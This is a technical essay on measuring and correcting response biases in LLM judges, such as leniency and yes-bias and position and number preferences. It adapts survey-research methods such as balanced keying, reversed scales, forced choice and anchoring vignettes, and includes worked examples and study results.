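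Meyer and colleagues reversed the order of the scale's labels and found the same link between reverse items and consistency. That doesn't rule out a preference for particular numbers. With the labels reversed, a model that favors 4 would switch from agreeing to disagreeing on forward and reverse items alike, and its answers would remain just as insensitive to content. A better test would be whether each model's bias changes sign, because an acquiescent model would switch numbers and go on agreeing.

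Another possible cause is post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Meyer and colleagues doubt this explanation because training models to please users should push them all towards agreement. Their argument rules out an effect common to all models, but companies train their models differently, and the study included no raw models for comparison.

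Tjuatja and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three Llama 2 models. The post-trained versions reacted less to rewordings that affect people's answers, especially those meant to produce acquiescence. Where both versions reacted to spelling changes, the effect was on average 68% larger in the post-trained ones. Post-training therefore changes how models react to the form of a question, though a comparison of three pairs of old models can't establish where the biases began.

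Poor handling of negation is a less likely cause of the questionnaire results. Reverse items often contain "not", and a model that overlooks it will seem to agree with opposite statements. But when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse items with negations, the correlations between the averages of forward and reverse items changed by only −0.03 to +0.08. Negation can still cause errors in yes-or-no questions, as it did in Hasan and colleagues' study.

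### From questionnaires to judging

Most of these studies asked models about themselves or had them play a person, so applying the results to judges is an inference. There is good reason to expect smaller biases in judging, because a judge can base its answer on errors and strengths in the text. An item such as "I like to go to parties" may have no true answer for a language model, in which case the format of the question determines the response.

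Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, studied a task closer to judging. People and eleven models rated short descriptions of other people, for instance by how close a relationship they could accept with the person described. Survey researchers use such descriptions because mixing several characteristics hides the purpose of the study, so people feel less pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. With models, naming a characteristic seemed to make socially acceptable answers more likely. Some models rated Syrians more favorably than Poles or Ukrainians, whereas the human raters were biased against people from predominantly Muslim countries. This is a reaction to content rather than a response style, but it shows that a method that reduces a bias in people can fail to do so in models.

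The table scores the five tests using evidence from judging tasks.

| Test | Result for judges | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from content | Met for position bias, untested for yes-bias in grading | Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of 908 biased comparisons |
| Stability | Met for repeated runs of one model | Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly and had a strong position bias |
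| Direction | Failed for order effects | With the same printed rubric, GPT-OSS-20B favored the first score and Gemma-3-27B the last |
| Moderators | Partly met for difficulty and ability, untested for effort | The median flip rate rose from 9% to 17% on harder comparisons |
| Generality | Failed for severity and position bias | Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on Portuguese essays and severe on English ones |

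Yes-bias counts as untested because the studies that reversed their questions did not use grading tasks. Braun's legal classification comes closest.

The stability result is weaker evidence of a resemblance than it looks. People's styles persist for years and across different questions, whereas a judge that repeats its verdict on the same prompt may just have little randomness in its output. A new version of the model also amounts to a new respondent, since scores shifted in all five upgrades that Sunkavalli examined.

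The judges' biases look more human in how they vary with difficulty and ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often than other judges on the harder comparisons, much as Krosnick and Alwin's more educated respondents showed little effect of order. However, some of the other judges' extra flips may be due to chance, since a judge that can't tell which answer is better will also contradict itself more often.

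The evidence on reasoning effort doesn't settle whether judges' biases resemble human response styles. Lin varied the reasoning effort of judges that checked exam answers, but those judges showed almost no severity for more effort to reduce. In Huang's moral dilemmas, reasoning weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias, as the human pattern would predict. But the bias was towards "no", whereas a model that skipped the step in which people reconsider a statement should say "yes" too often.

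For anyone who wants to correct a judge, the most important difference from human response styles is that a judge's biases are less consistent across tasks. Human styles don't carry over perfectly either, as Krosnick's figures showed. But a judge's bias can change direction when the task changes, as Llama 3.3 70B's severity did, or when only the prompt's layout changes, as position bias did in the study by Zarei and colleagues. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the scores on another task worse.

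## Balanced keying, reversed scales and forced choice

In balanced keying, the developer asks the judge about the same texts in two opposite ways and estimates the bias from the answers, so there is no need to carry over a correction from another task.

### Asking each question twice

For yes-or-no verdicts, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write each criterion as two questions with opposite answers, such as "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?"
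2. Ask each question in a new conversation.
3. Recode the second question, so that a "no" to "Is this answer wrong?" counts as a favorable verdict.
4. Average the two shares of favorable verdicts to get the corrected share.
5. Halve the difference between the two shares and report the result as the bias.

Suppose a judge says "yes" to "Is it correct?" for 90% of texts and "yes" to "Is it wrong?" for 40% of them. After recoding, the second question gives 60% favorable verdicts. The corrected share is the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%. The bias is half the difference, or 15 points towards "yes". (These are the same two estimates as for forward and reverse items, with "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as 0.)

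The judge must also have contradicted itself by answering "yes" to both questions for at least 30% of the texts, since 90% and 40% add up to 130%. The corrected share does not show which of those texts are correct, so a developer who needs a verdict on each one should send them to a person or a stronger judge. People contradict themselves too. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) cites studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite items too similarly.

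Step 2 needs a new conversation because a judge that can see its first answer may make the second one agree with it, which would hide the bias. Survey researchers can't erase a respondent's memory, so the best they can do is scatter related items among unrelated ones, as Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert recommend in *Reversed Item Bias*.

Some evidence suggests that the correction works on models. In the moral dilemmas that Huang used, stances corrected this way agreed with those the models gave on rating scales and in free text. The correction removes the lean towards "yes" whether it comes from the word, its position or the affirmative verdict, but it doesn't show which of these is the cause. If the developer later replaces "yes" and "no" with letters, verdict attachment may appear, so they have to measure the bias again.

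Reversing a question doesn't detect leniency, so the corrected share still includes it. The 75% therefore estimates the share of answers this judge would pass without its lean towards "yes", and the true share of correct answers could be much lower.

### Very high and very low pass rates

The correction assumes that the bias adds the same number of points everywhere, which is impossible near 0% and 100%. Suppose the judge would, without its bias, call 98% of another set of texts correct. A 15-point bias toward "yes" would raise its "yes" answers to the first question to 113%, so they stop at 100%, but its "yes" answers to the second question can still rise from 2% to 17%.

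The corrected share is then the average of 100% and 83%, or 91.5%. That is 6.5 points below the true 98%, while the uncorrected 100% was only 2 points too high. With very bad texts the corrected share is too high, and a true 2% becomes 8.5%.

A better assumption is that the bias is constant in log-odds, as in Huang's logistic curve. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the first example, the favorable shares of 90% and 60% have log-odds of 2.20 and 0.41. Their average is 1.30, which converts back to a share of 79%, whereas averaging the shares directly gives 75%. The bias is half the difference between the log-odds, or 0.90.

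The same bias looks much smaller on easy texts. At a true share of 98%, it produces favorable shares of 99.2% and 95.2%, so the simple method would give a bias of 2 points for a judge that showed 15 points on the first set. A developer should therefore measure the bias on texts about as difficult as the ones that matter.

The log-odds method is undefined when a share is exactly 0% or 100%, and it works better for texts of similar quality than for a set that mixes very good and very bad ones.

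### Negations, opposites and renumbered scales

The two questions in a pair have to be true opposites. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, points out that agreeing with "They should do it" commits a model to rejecting "They should not do it", but that the converse does not hold. Someone who thinks an act is allowed but not required can reject both.

The same problem arises in grading. If an answer is mediocre, a judge should say "no" to both "Is this answer excellent?" and "Is this answer poor?" If 30% of the answers are mediocre, a perfect judge will seem to be biased 15 points towards "no".

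Even true opposites can be worded badly. Solís Salazar lists three ways to put a negative into a statement about honest people: "not honest", "dishonest" and "not dishonest". The third contains two negatives but points in the same direction as "honest".

These forms can help show why a respondent contradicts itself. In *Misresponse to Survey Questions*, Baumgartner uses the words "talkative" and "quiet" to work out the pattern of answers that each kind of misreading produces. The table applies the same logic to a judge rating an accurate answer.

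| Statement | Right response | Judge overlooks "not" | Judge reads "inaccurate" as "accurate" | Judge ignores all reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is accurate" | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| "It is not accurate" | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| "It is inaccurate" | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| "It is not inaccurate" | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

An acquiescent judge would also agree with all four statements, so it looks the same as the judge in the last column, which ignores reversals. The two differ when the answer being judged is inaccurate, because the acquiescent judge still agrees with every statement while the judge that ignores reversals disagrees with every statement.

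A lean towards agreement makes the bias estimate positive on both good and bad texts, while misreading makes it positive on good texts and negative on bad ones. Averaging the two questions doesn't remove the error from misreading, and instead pulls the scores of good and bad texts towards the middle.

Survey writers often reverse an item by using an opposite word instead of "not", but that has risks too. In Baumgartner's example, the only misreading clearly different from zero was tied to the opposite word, "quiet", which isn't the exact reverse of "talkative".

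For models, direct evidence against negated questions comes from *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight judges that check whether a computer-generated image matches its prompt. If the prompt asked for "a non-wooden bench", the judge answered either "Is the bench wooden?" or "Is the bench non-wooden?" The study compared the verdicts on 600 images with the majority vote of three people.

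All eight judges agreed less with people when the question contained the negation. Agreement fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is multiplied here by 100. Using a larger model didn't reliably reduce the loss. Qwen3-VL lost 15.6 points with 8 billion parameters and 7.8 with 32 billion, but InternVL3.5 lost 18.8 with 8 billion and 16.9 with 38 billion.

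Misreading may not explain the whole loss. Adding the negation also changes the right answer for a correct image from "no" to "yes", so a judge that tended to answer "no" would do worse too.

Renumbering keeps the question but reverses the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent". The developer then subtracts each reversed score from 6 to convert it to the standard scale. If a judge favors high numbers, its scores on the standard scale are too high and its converted scores are too low, so the two errors cancel in the average.

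Reversing the numbers on a 1-to-5 scale doesn't remove a judge's bias toward the label "Excellent", because the judge will pick that label on both scales. A bias toward the number 3 also remains, because reverse scoring subtracts the rating from 6, which leaves 3 unchanged. If the prompt lists the levels from 1 to 5 both times, "Excellent" moves from last place to first, and the developer can't tell a number bias from a position bias.

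| Change | What it cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite question, same answer options | A lean towards "yes", agreement or one end of the scale | Leniency, misread questions, extreme and midpoint responding |
| Same question, renumbered scale | A preference for high or low numbers | Leniency, a preference for a label or for the middle number |
| Choice between two texts, in both orders | Severity, leniency that affects both texts equally, net position bias | A preference for features such as length |

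Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for a whole questionnaire did not solve the problem in models. They suggest reversing it for only half the items, which would avoid rewriting any statements, but nobody had tested this on models when they wrote. According to the online textbook chapter *Acquiescence Bias*, Barnette found in 2000 that reversing half of the response options led people to give more accurate and more varied answers.

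### Objections from survey research

Weijters and Baumgartner (2012) recommend using reversed items with caution, though some survey researchers think these items do more harm than good. Their paper, *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, reviews the arguments and examines 1,330 items from published marketing scales. They credit reversed items with controlling acquiescence, interrupting thoughtless answers and covering more of the subject. The drawbacks they list are lower reliability and answers that seem to measure two things instead of one.

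Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, are more critical. They gave 374 people in Spain three versions, at least a week apart, of a 20-item questionnaire about confidence in one's own abilities. One version had only positive items ("I am able to overcome obstacles"), one had only reversed items ("I feel unable to overcome obstacles") and one had ten of each.

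Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability based on how strongly the items correlate, was 0.932 for the positive version, 0.921 for the reversed version and 0.879 for the mixed one. A statistical model with one factor, or underlying trait, fitted the mixed version poorly. A model with separate factors for the positive and reversed items fitted much better.

The wording also changed the scores. After recoding, people averaged 72.1 out of 100 on the positive version and 77.3 on the reversed one. The researchers found that these differences disappeared when they controlled for verbal comprehension, and concluded that mixing positive and reversed items favors people with better verbal skills.

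The lower reliability is partly a sign that the correction is working. Two positive items share both the person's trait and the person's bias, so alpha counts the bias as consistency. In a mixed scale, the bias raises the scores on one half of the items and lowers them on the other, and this false consistency disappears. (The models that Meyer and colleagues tested lost nearly all their apparent consistency on balanced measures.)

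The Spanish data allow a rough check of how much this explains. Scores on the positive and reversed versions correlated at 0.67 after correcting for unreliability. If a constant bias were the only reason they disagreed, it would account for about a sixth of the variation between people. That much bias would lower alpha in a mixed version from about 0.93 to 0.90, about half the observed drop. The rest probably comes from misread items and opposites that don't quite match.

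The average scores give some support to mixing. Balanced keying should produce an average halfway between those of the other two versions, and the mixed version averaged 74.2, close to the midpoint of 74.7.

Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert also argue against using items in only one direction. Such a scale looks cleaner, but it still contains the bias, and researchers can no longer separate that bias from the content. In their surveys of 306 adults in the United Kingdom and 595 in the United States, inconsistency between regular and reversed items accounted for about 9% and 8% of the variance in the answers.

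They distinguish three causes of problems with reversed items. Acquiescence affects the choice of an answer. Carelessness affects reading, as when someone assumes the next item points the same way as the last. Confirmation bias affects memory, because a question about being talkative brings talkative moments to mind. In the US study, direct measures of acquiescence and carelessness predicted inconsistency, though each explained little of the variance. Confirmation bias was weak in the British study and absent in the US study.

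Asking each question in a new conversation prevents the careless carry-over, because no earlier items set an expectation, but it does not prevent confirmation bias. "Is this answer wrong?" may lead a judge to look for errors, and "Is it correct?" may lead it to look for strengths. The judge could then answer "yes" both times without a general tendency to agree. If it found a real error only when asked about errors, averaging the two verdicts would discard useful information, so the judge's reasons are worth reading when its verdicts conflict.

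The reliability objection is weaker for judges than for questionnaires. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that reliability coefficients depend partly on the texts a judge scores, and that answering any question about the judge itself requires known correct answers or varied phrasings. The verbal-skill objection applies better to judges, since models also make mistakes with negation.

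### Seven judges on reversed scales

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested renumbering on four open models and three from OpenAI. The models scored one text at a time. The texts came from five benchmarks and included summaries, chatbot answers and answers to questions with a verifiable solution. Four of the benchmarks used a scale from 1 to 5, and the fifth, MT-Bench, used a scale from 1 to 10.

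Each judge scored every text on the standard scale, on the reversed scale and then on the standard scale again. The repeat run matters because some judges change their scores even when the prompt stays the same. The researchers measured how often two scores matched exactly, with the reversed scores converted back, and calculated:

excess disagreement = agreement between the two standard runs − agreement between the standard and reversed runs

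When judges scored summaries, reversing the scale caused about 17 percentage points of disagreement beyond that in the repeat run for Gemma-4-31B, but only about 4 for gpt-5.4. The two judges gave the same score on both scales at similar rates, 80.8% for Gemma-4-31B and 81.9% for gpt-5.4. In the repeat run, however, Gemma-4-31B matched its own standard scores 97.7% of the time, compared with 86.2% for gpt-5.4. Accounting for the repeat run moved Gemma-4-31B from second to sixth of the seven judges for robustness.

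Excess disagreement was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a practical effect, in 30. In 25 of those 30, the 95% interval also lay above zero. The largest value was 0.333, for Gemma-4-31B on MT-Bench, although exact matches are harder to get on a ten-point scale. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had more excess disagreement than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks, so a larger model does not necessarily have less of it.

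Judges were steadier when they could check a criterion against other material. For six of the seven judges, the numbering mattered least when they rated whether a summary was consistent with its source, and most when they rated its coherence or relevance. But gpt-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, and safety ratings were among the most affected even though their criteria were fairly explicit.

The repeat run covers only the standard scale, and judges might repeat their scores less often on the reversed one. Kim and colleagues checked this for gpt-4o-mini on the summaries. The judge repeated its scores 90.2% of the time on the standard scale and 86.6% on the reversed scale, but its scores matched across the two scales only 65.0% of the time. Using both repeat runs as the baseline lowered the excess from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so lower repeatability on the reversed scale explains little of the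 excess for this judge.

A bigger problem may be that the reversed prompts contradicted themselves. Most of the standard prompts tell the judge to assign a 5 only when it is hard to find any flaw. The paper describes the reversed prompts as identical apart from the score scale, but doesn't say explicitly whether that instruction changed too. If it didn't, some of the disagreement comes from the contradiction. A developer who renumbers a scale should change every number in the prompt that refers to it.

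Excess disagreement also doesn't show the direction of a change in score, and it counts a one-point change as much as a four-point change. The direction is easy to calculate from the same scores, because half the difference between a judge's average standard score and its average converted score estimates its preference for high numbers.

### Averaging both directions

Kim and colleagues then averaged each text's standard and converted scores. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, this improved rank agreement with people in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by up to 0.040. On the three benchmarks where the task is to identify the better answer, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, though only nine of the gains were clearly above zero. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on RewardBench, for example, rose from 82.8% to 85.9%.

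But these comparisons test an average of two judgments against a single judgment. Averaging any two scores can reduce random error, and it also breaks ties by allowing half points. A fair test has to compare the mixed average with the average of two runs in the same direction, which also uses two judgments.

The paper's appendix reports this test for the four open models on all five benchmarks, 20 settings in total. Mixing directions was clearly better than two standard runs in four settings and clearly worse in two. It never differed clearly from two reversed runs, so it did not clearly beat both alternatives in any setting.

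For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, mixing the standard and reversed scales beat two standard runs by 2.84 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.19, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.90. Some of the gain seems to have come from the reversed scale suiting this task better, and a developer could have had nearly all of the benefit by running that scale twice.

Kim and colleagues' results don't settle whether renumbering removes a number preference, because rank agreement and accuracy in picking the better answer stay the same when every text's score shifts equally. The correction should help most when the absolute score matters, as with a pass mark, but they did not test that. For ranking texts, their results give no general reason to run the scale once in each direction rather than twice in one direction, though the reversed run is still useful as a diagnostic.

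### Forced choice

A forced-choice question makes the respondent choose between options instead of rating each one. For a judge, the options are usually two texts. If a severe judge takes s points off everything, it values the texts at θ₁ − s and θ₂ − s. The difference is θ₁ − θ₂, so the severity cancels without anyone having to estimate it.

Forced choice also removes information about absolute quality. The judge will pick a winner whether both answers are good or both are bad, and a chatbot that wins 60% of its comparisons may only have had weak opponents. To know whether an answer is safe to release, a developer still needs a rating, a pass mark or a comparison with a text of known quality.

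Forced choice also replaces a scale bias with order effects. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three judges compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Their verdicts failed to reverse properly on 25.3% of the pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. The developer therefore has to run each comparison in both orders. Repeating it in one order is not enough, since Norman and colleagues found strong position bias even in judges that gave almost the same verdicts every time.

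Psychologists more often use forced choice with two statements about one person, to stop people from claiming every virtue. Someone who rates "I respect others" and "I remain calm under pressure" separately can agree strongly with both, but someone who has to say which is more accurate can't. This works only if the two statements are similarly flattering.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried this on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote 50 fictional characters with known scores on five personality traits and had each model answer as each character. The models rated 60 statements one by one. They also compared the same statements in 30 pairs, using a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated how desirable each statement was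 on a nine-point scale, and the ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18.

The models completed both formats twice, once told to be honest and once told to make a really good impression. With separate ratings, the instruction to make a good impression moved every model towards the desirable end of all five traits. With matched pairs, the shift was much smaller for most models, but some still shifted noticeably.

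However, the estimated traits matched the characters' true traits less closely with forced choice, with most correlations still at 0.50 or above. Having less data may explain part of the loss, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

Suppose a judge sees "accurate", "complete" and "clear" in all three possible pairs and picks the word in each pair that better describes a text. If each pick earns a point, every text gets three points in total, whether it is excellent or terrible. Psychologists call these scores ipsative. They show which qualities are strongest within one text but can't be used to compare texts.

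Okada and colleagues used an item response model instead. It gives each statement a strength μ, equal to the trait behind the statement multiplied by a weight, and predicts the comparison from the difference:

η = (μ_right − μ_left)/√2

A higher η makes stronger answers in favor of the right-hand statement more likely. In principle, this puts all respondents on a common scale, but the matching limits what the model can recover. If neuroticism is scored as its opposite, emotional stability, each of the 30 pairs contains either two statements that indicate desirable traits or two that indicate undesirable ones. If a respondent's levels of all five traits rise equally, both sides of each pair change by similar amounts, so the comparison changes little.

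The format therefore partly explains why the good-impression instruction produced only a small shift. It would also make it hard to detect a character who really was better on all five traits.

That matters more for grading than for personality, because a good answer may well be accurate, complete and clear at once. Matched statements could still be useful for feedback. A judge that tends to flatter would have to name a weakness if asked which of two equally serious criticisms fits a text better. Its choice would not show whether the weakness was serious enough to reject the text.

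## Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a fixed example that every respondent rates on the same scale as the main question. Since the example is the same for everyone, two respondents who rate it differently are probably using the scale differently. Vignettes can correct for both leniency and severity while keeping information about absolute quality. Reversing a question doesn't detect leniency, and forced choice cancels severity only by discarding that information.

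### Political influence in China and Mexico

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed anchoring vignettes for surveys that compare countries. In one survey, they asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that mattered to them. The answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

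The same people then answered the question about five invented characters who lack clean drinking water. At one end of the range, Alison and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win. At the other end, Moses can't vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

The Chinese respondents reported more political influence than the Mexican ones, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. Comparing each person's answer with their ratings of the vignette characters reversed the result. Among the Chinese respondents, 40% rated their own influence below that of Moses, one of the characters.

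### Recoding a rating as a place

The simplest correction replaces each rating with its place among the vignettes. A rating can be below a single vignette, equal to it or above it, which makes three places. Every further vignette adds two, so J vignettes in order of quality give 2J + 1 places. With a weak vignette rated z₁, a strong one rated z₂ and a target (the text to be graded) rated y, the five places are:

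1. y is below z₁
2. y equals z₁
3. y is between z₁ and z₂
4. y equals z₂
5. y is above z₂

Suppose two judges rate the same three texts:

| | Weak vignette | Strong vignette | Target | Place of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The judges' ratings of the target differ by one point, but so do their ratings of each vignette. After recoding, the target is in third place for both judges.

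The recoding shows only that Judge A is more lenient than Judge B. To find out which is closer to human standards, the developer needs human scores for the vignettes. If people agree that the vignettes deserve a 2 and a 4, Judge B uses the scale as they do and Judge A scores a point too high.

A place doesn't show how far the target is from either vignette. King and colleagues also derive a formula for ratings without steps, which keeps the distance:

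position = (y − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁)

The position is 0 for a text as good as the weak vignette and 1 for one as good as the strong vignette. Both judges put the target at 0.5, or 3 on the human scale. A judge that rated the vignettes 1 and 5 and the target 3 would also put the target at 0.5, so the formula corrects for a judge that stretches the scale as well as one that shifts it. The formula assumes the judge stretches the whole scale evenly, whereas the recoding depends only on the order of the ratings.

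### Ties and misordered vignettes

The recoding becomes less precise when a respondent gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in the wrong order. More than one of the five conditions can then be true, and the place becomes a range from the lowest true condition to the highest. Wand, King and Lau, in *anchors*, a guide to software for analyzing vignettes, list all 13 patterns for two vignettes. Five of them are enough to show the problem:

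| Weak vignette | Strong vignette | Target | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Ties and errors do no harm if the target is clearly above or below both vignettes. In the last row, however, the vignettes provide no information about the target.

Researchers can leave out the ranges, divide each one evenly among its places, or use a statistical model to estimate which place is likeliest. They can also test the worst case by assigning the ranges so that as many respondents as possible share the same place. In the survey that Wand and colleagues analyze, the four methods produced quite different results for the same two regions.

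That survey asked 3,500 people about freedom of speech and included six vignettes. The most common response, from 233 people, was to give all six the same rating. Only 773 people used at least two ratings and never contradicted the researchers' order. The vignettes were partly at fault, because respondents tended to reverse two neighboring pairs. Swapping each pair in the researchers' order raised the number from 773 to 1,246. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, a study of refugees, also reports misordered vignettes in about 30% of its data.

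Ties could be a serious problem for LLM judges that use little of the scale, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, because they would often give neighboring vignettes the same score. Averaging the scores from several calls, with the score options in different orders, would break some of the ties.

### Using vignettes to find thresholds

King and colleagues also built a statistical model that treats ties and misorderings as the result of random error. In the model, a respondent perceives a level of influence and turns it into an answer by comparing it with a set of thresholds, τ:

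perceived level of the respondent's own influence = μ + random error

perceived level of a vignette = θ + random error

answer = k if the perceived level is between τₖ₋₁ and τₖ

The thresholds can differ between respondents, depending on characteristics such as country and age. Someone with low thresholds needs little influence to answer "some say". From self-ratings alone, researchers can't tell whether someone who gives that answer has low thresholds or a lot of influence. The vignettes resolve this because θ is the same for everyone, so a group that rates Moses higher must have lower thresholds.

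A standard model put China 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico, but adding the vignettes put it 0.36 below. The threshold between "no say" and "little say" was about 1.06 lower in China than in Mexico, which explains why Chinese respondents reported more influence than Mexican respondents despite having less.

Because the model estimates thresholds from respondents' characteristics, only some respondents have to rate the vignettes. This saves money in a survey, but an LLM judge can rate every vignette many times at little cost.

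### Two assumptions

Both versions of the method depend on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a respondent uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and for the target. It fails if people who feel inferior to the characters set a higher bar for "a lot of say" when rating themselves than when rating the characters. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents see the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some people read Alison's story as about elections and others as about personal connections.

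An objective measurement gives the method some support. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye chart test. The Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision on the test. An analysis of the self-ratings alone found a difference between the countries of only 0.01 standard deviations. Correcting the ratings with vignettes increased the difference to 0.46, in the same direction as the test results.

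Other tests have found evidence against the assumptions. *Slipping anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) examined how older people in England rated their memory and thinking and their physical abilities. If everyone sees the same levels in the vignettes, the perceived gap between any two vignettes shouldn't vary with a person's characteristics, but it did. To test response consistency, the study used objective measures of health to estimate the thresholds people applied to themselves and compared these with the thresholds they applied to the vignettes. The two sets differed, although a weaker test did not reject the assumption for memory and thinking.

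*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on data from people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. Both failed in comparisons between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in some, mostly African, and failed in others, mostly Asian. Vignettes are therefore least reliable for comparing countries, which is the purpose King and colleagues intended them for.

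Some of the problems with anchoring vignettes are specific to people. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* points out that respondents have to imagine a stranger from a long description and then rate that person instead of themselves. Their ratings are also inconsistent. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, 93 people rated the same health vignettes twice. The average ratings hardly changed, but agreement between a person's two ratings was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. A correction based on one set of ratings adds that noise to the person's score.

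### Correlations that the correction creates

The noise can also make corrected scores look better than they are. *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports* (von Davier, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the recoding raises Cronbach's alpha and the correlations between corrected answers whether or not the assumptions hold. Both increased even when the answers were independent random draws.

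A simplified correction shows how this happens. Suppose a person's answers to two questions, y₁ and y₂, and their vignette rating, v, are all independent and have a variance of 1. Subtracting the vignette rating from both answers gives:

Cov(y₁ − v, y₂ − v) = Var(v) = 1

Var(y₁ − v) = Var(y₂ − v) = 2

The corrected answers have a correlation of 1/2, although the original answers were uncorrelated. The correlation comes entirely from the vignette rating, which is now part of both corrected answers.

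If a judge rates the vignettes again alongside each text, the error in those ratings varies from text to text and can make separate criteria seem correlated. If a developer instead subtracts one fixed set of vignette ratings from all of the judge's scores, any error shifts every text's score equally and can't create a correlation across texts. In either case, the developer needs human scores for texts outside the vignette set to check whether the correction worked.

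In 2014, Bolt, Lu and Kim proposed a statistical model that uses vignettes to measure and control response styles. *Modeling Response Style Using Vignettes and Person-Specific Item Response Theory* lists questions that earlier work on such models had left open, including how many vignettes the models need and whether the corrected scores better predict external outcomes.

### Vignettes for an LLM judge

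Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of anchoring vignettes on LLM judges. Response consistency may hold better for judges than for people, because a survey respondent rates themselves and then a stranger, whereas a judge rates someone else's text both times. If the prompts are identical and nothing marks a text as a vignette, the judge should be less likely to apply a different standard.

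Vignette equivalence may be harder to achieve because text quality depends on several criteria. For example, a judge that gives more weight to style could rate a fluent answer with a factual error higher than a judge that gives more weight to accuracy. Each criterion therefore needs its own set of vignettes that differ only on that criterion.

Three answers of similar length to "Why do we have seasons?" could serve as vignettes for accuracy and completeness. The weak one says that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, which is false. The middle one attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis but doesn't explain how the tilt causes them. The strong one adds that the tilt gives each hemisphere longer days and more direct sunlight for half the year.

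A developer could use the following procedure:

1. Choose or write texts of the same kind as the targets, with several at each level of quality.
2. Have several people score them independently, and keep only the texts on whose level they agree.
3. Mix the vignettes with ordinary texts and have every judge rate each one in a separate call, with the same prompt as for the targets.
4. Repeat the ratings, varying the order of the score options.
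5. Check whether each judge puts the vignettes in the agreed order, then compute the positions of the targets.
6. Rate the vignettes again after every change to the model, the prompt or the rubric.

Suppose a judge rates the two vignettes 2 and 4 and a batch of target texts 3.2 on average. After an update, it rates the vignettes 1.5 and 3.5 and the same batch 2.7. Both times, the batch average is 0.6 of the way from the lower vignette to the higher one, so the judge has become half a point more severe and the batch average is still equivalent to 3.2 on the old scale.

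The vignettes should surround the targets. King and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first two or three vignettes, as long as they were close to the respondents' own levels. Errors in the vignette ratings matter much more for a target outside the vignettes' range. If each average vignette rating has a standard error of 0.1, these errors contribute a standard error of about 0.07 to the estimate for a target halfway between two vignettes. If the vignettes are half a point apart and the target is 1.5 points above the weaker one, the contribution is about 0.36. A developer with a pass mark should put vignettes on both sides of it.

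### How many texts a correction needs

The closest existing work on judges uses larger sets of human-scored texts. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), different judges gave the same conversations very different distributions of scores, and Qwen2.5 consistently scored them too low. The researchers compare each new judge's scores with human scores on an anchor set, then convert the judge's scores with a function fitted to the difference. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches percentiles instead, so a score at the 80th percentile of the judge's scores becomes the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores.

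Matching the distribution of human scores doesn't show that a judge scores texts correctly. A judge that ranked texts at random could match it too. Vignettes provide an additional check, because such a judge would put them in the wrong order.

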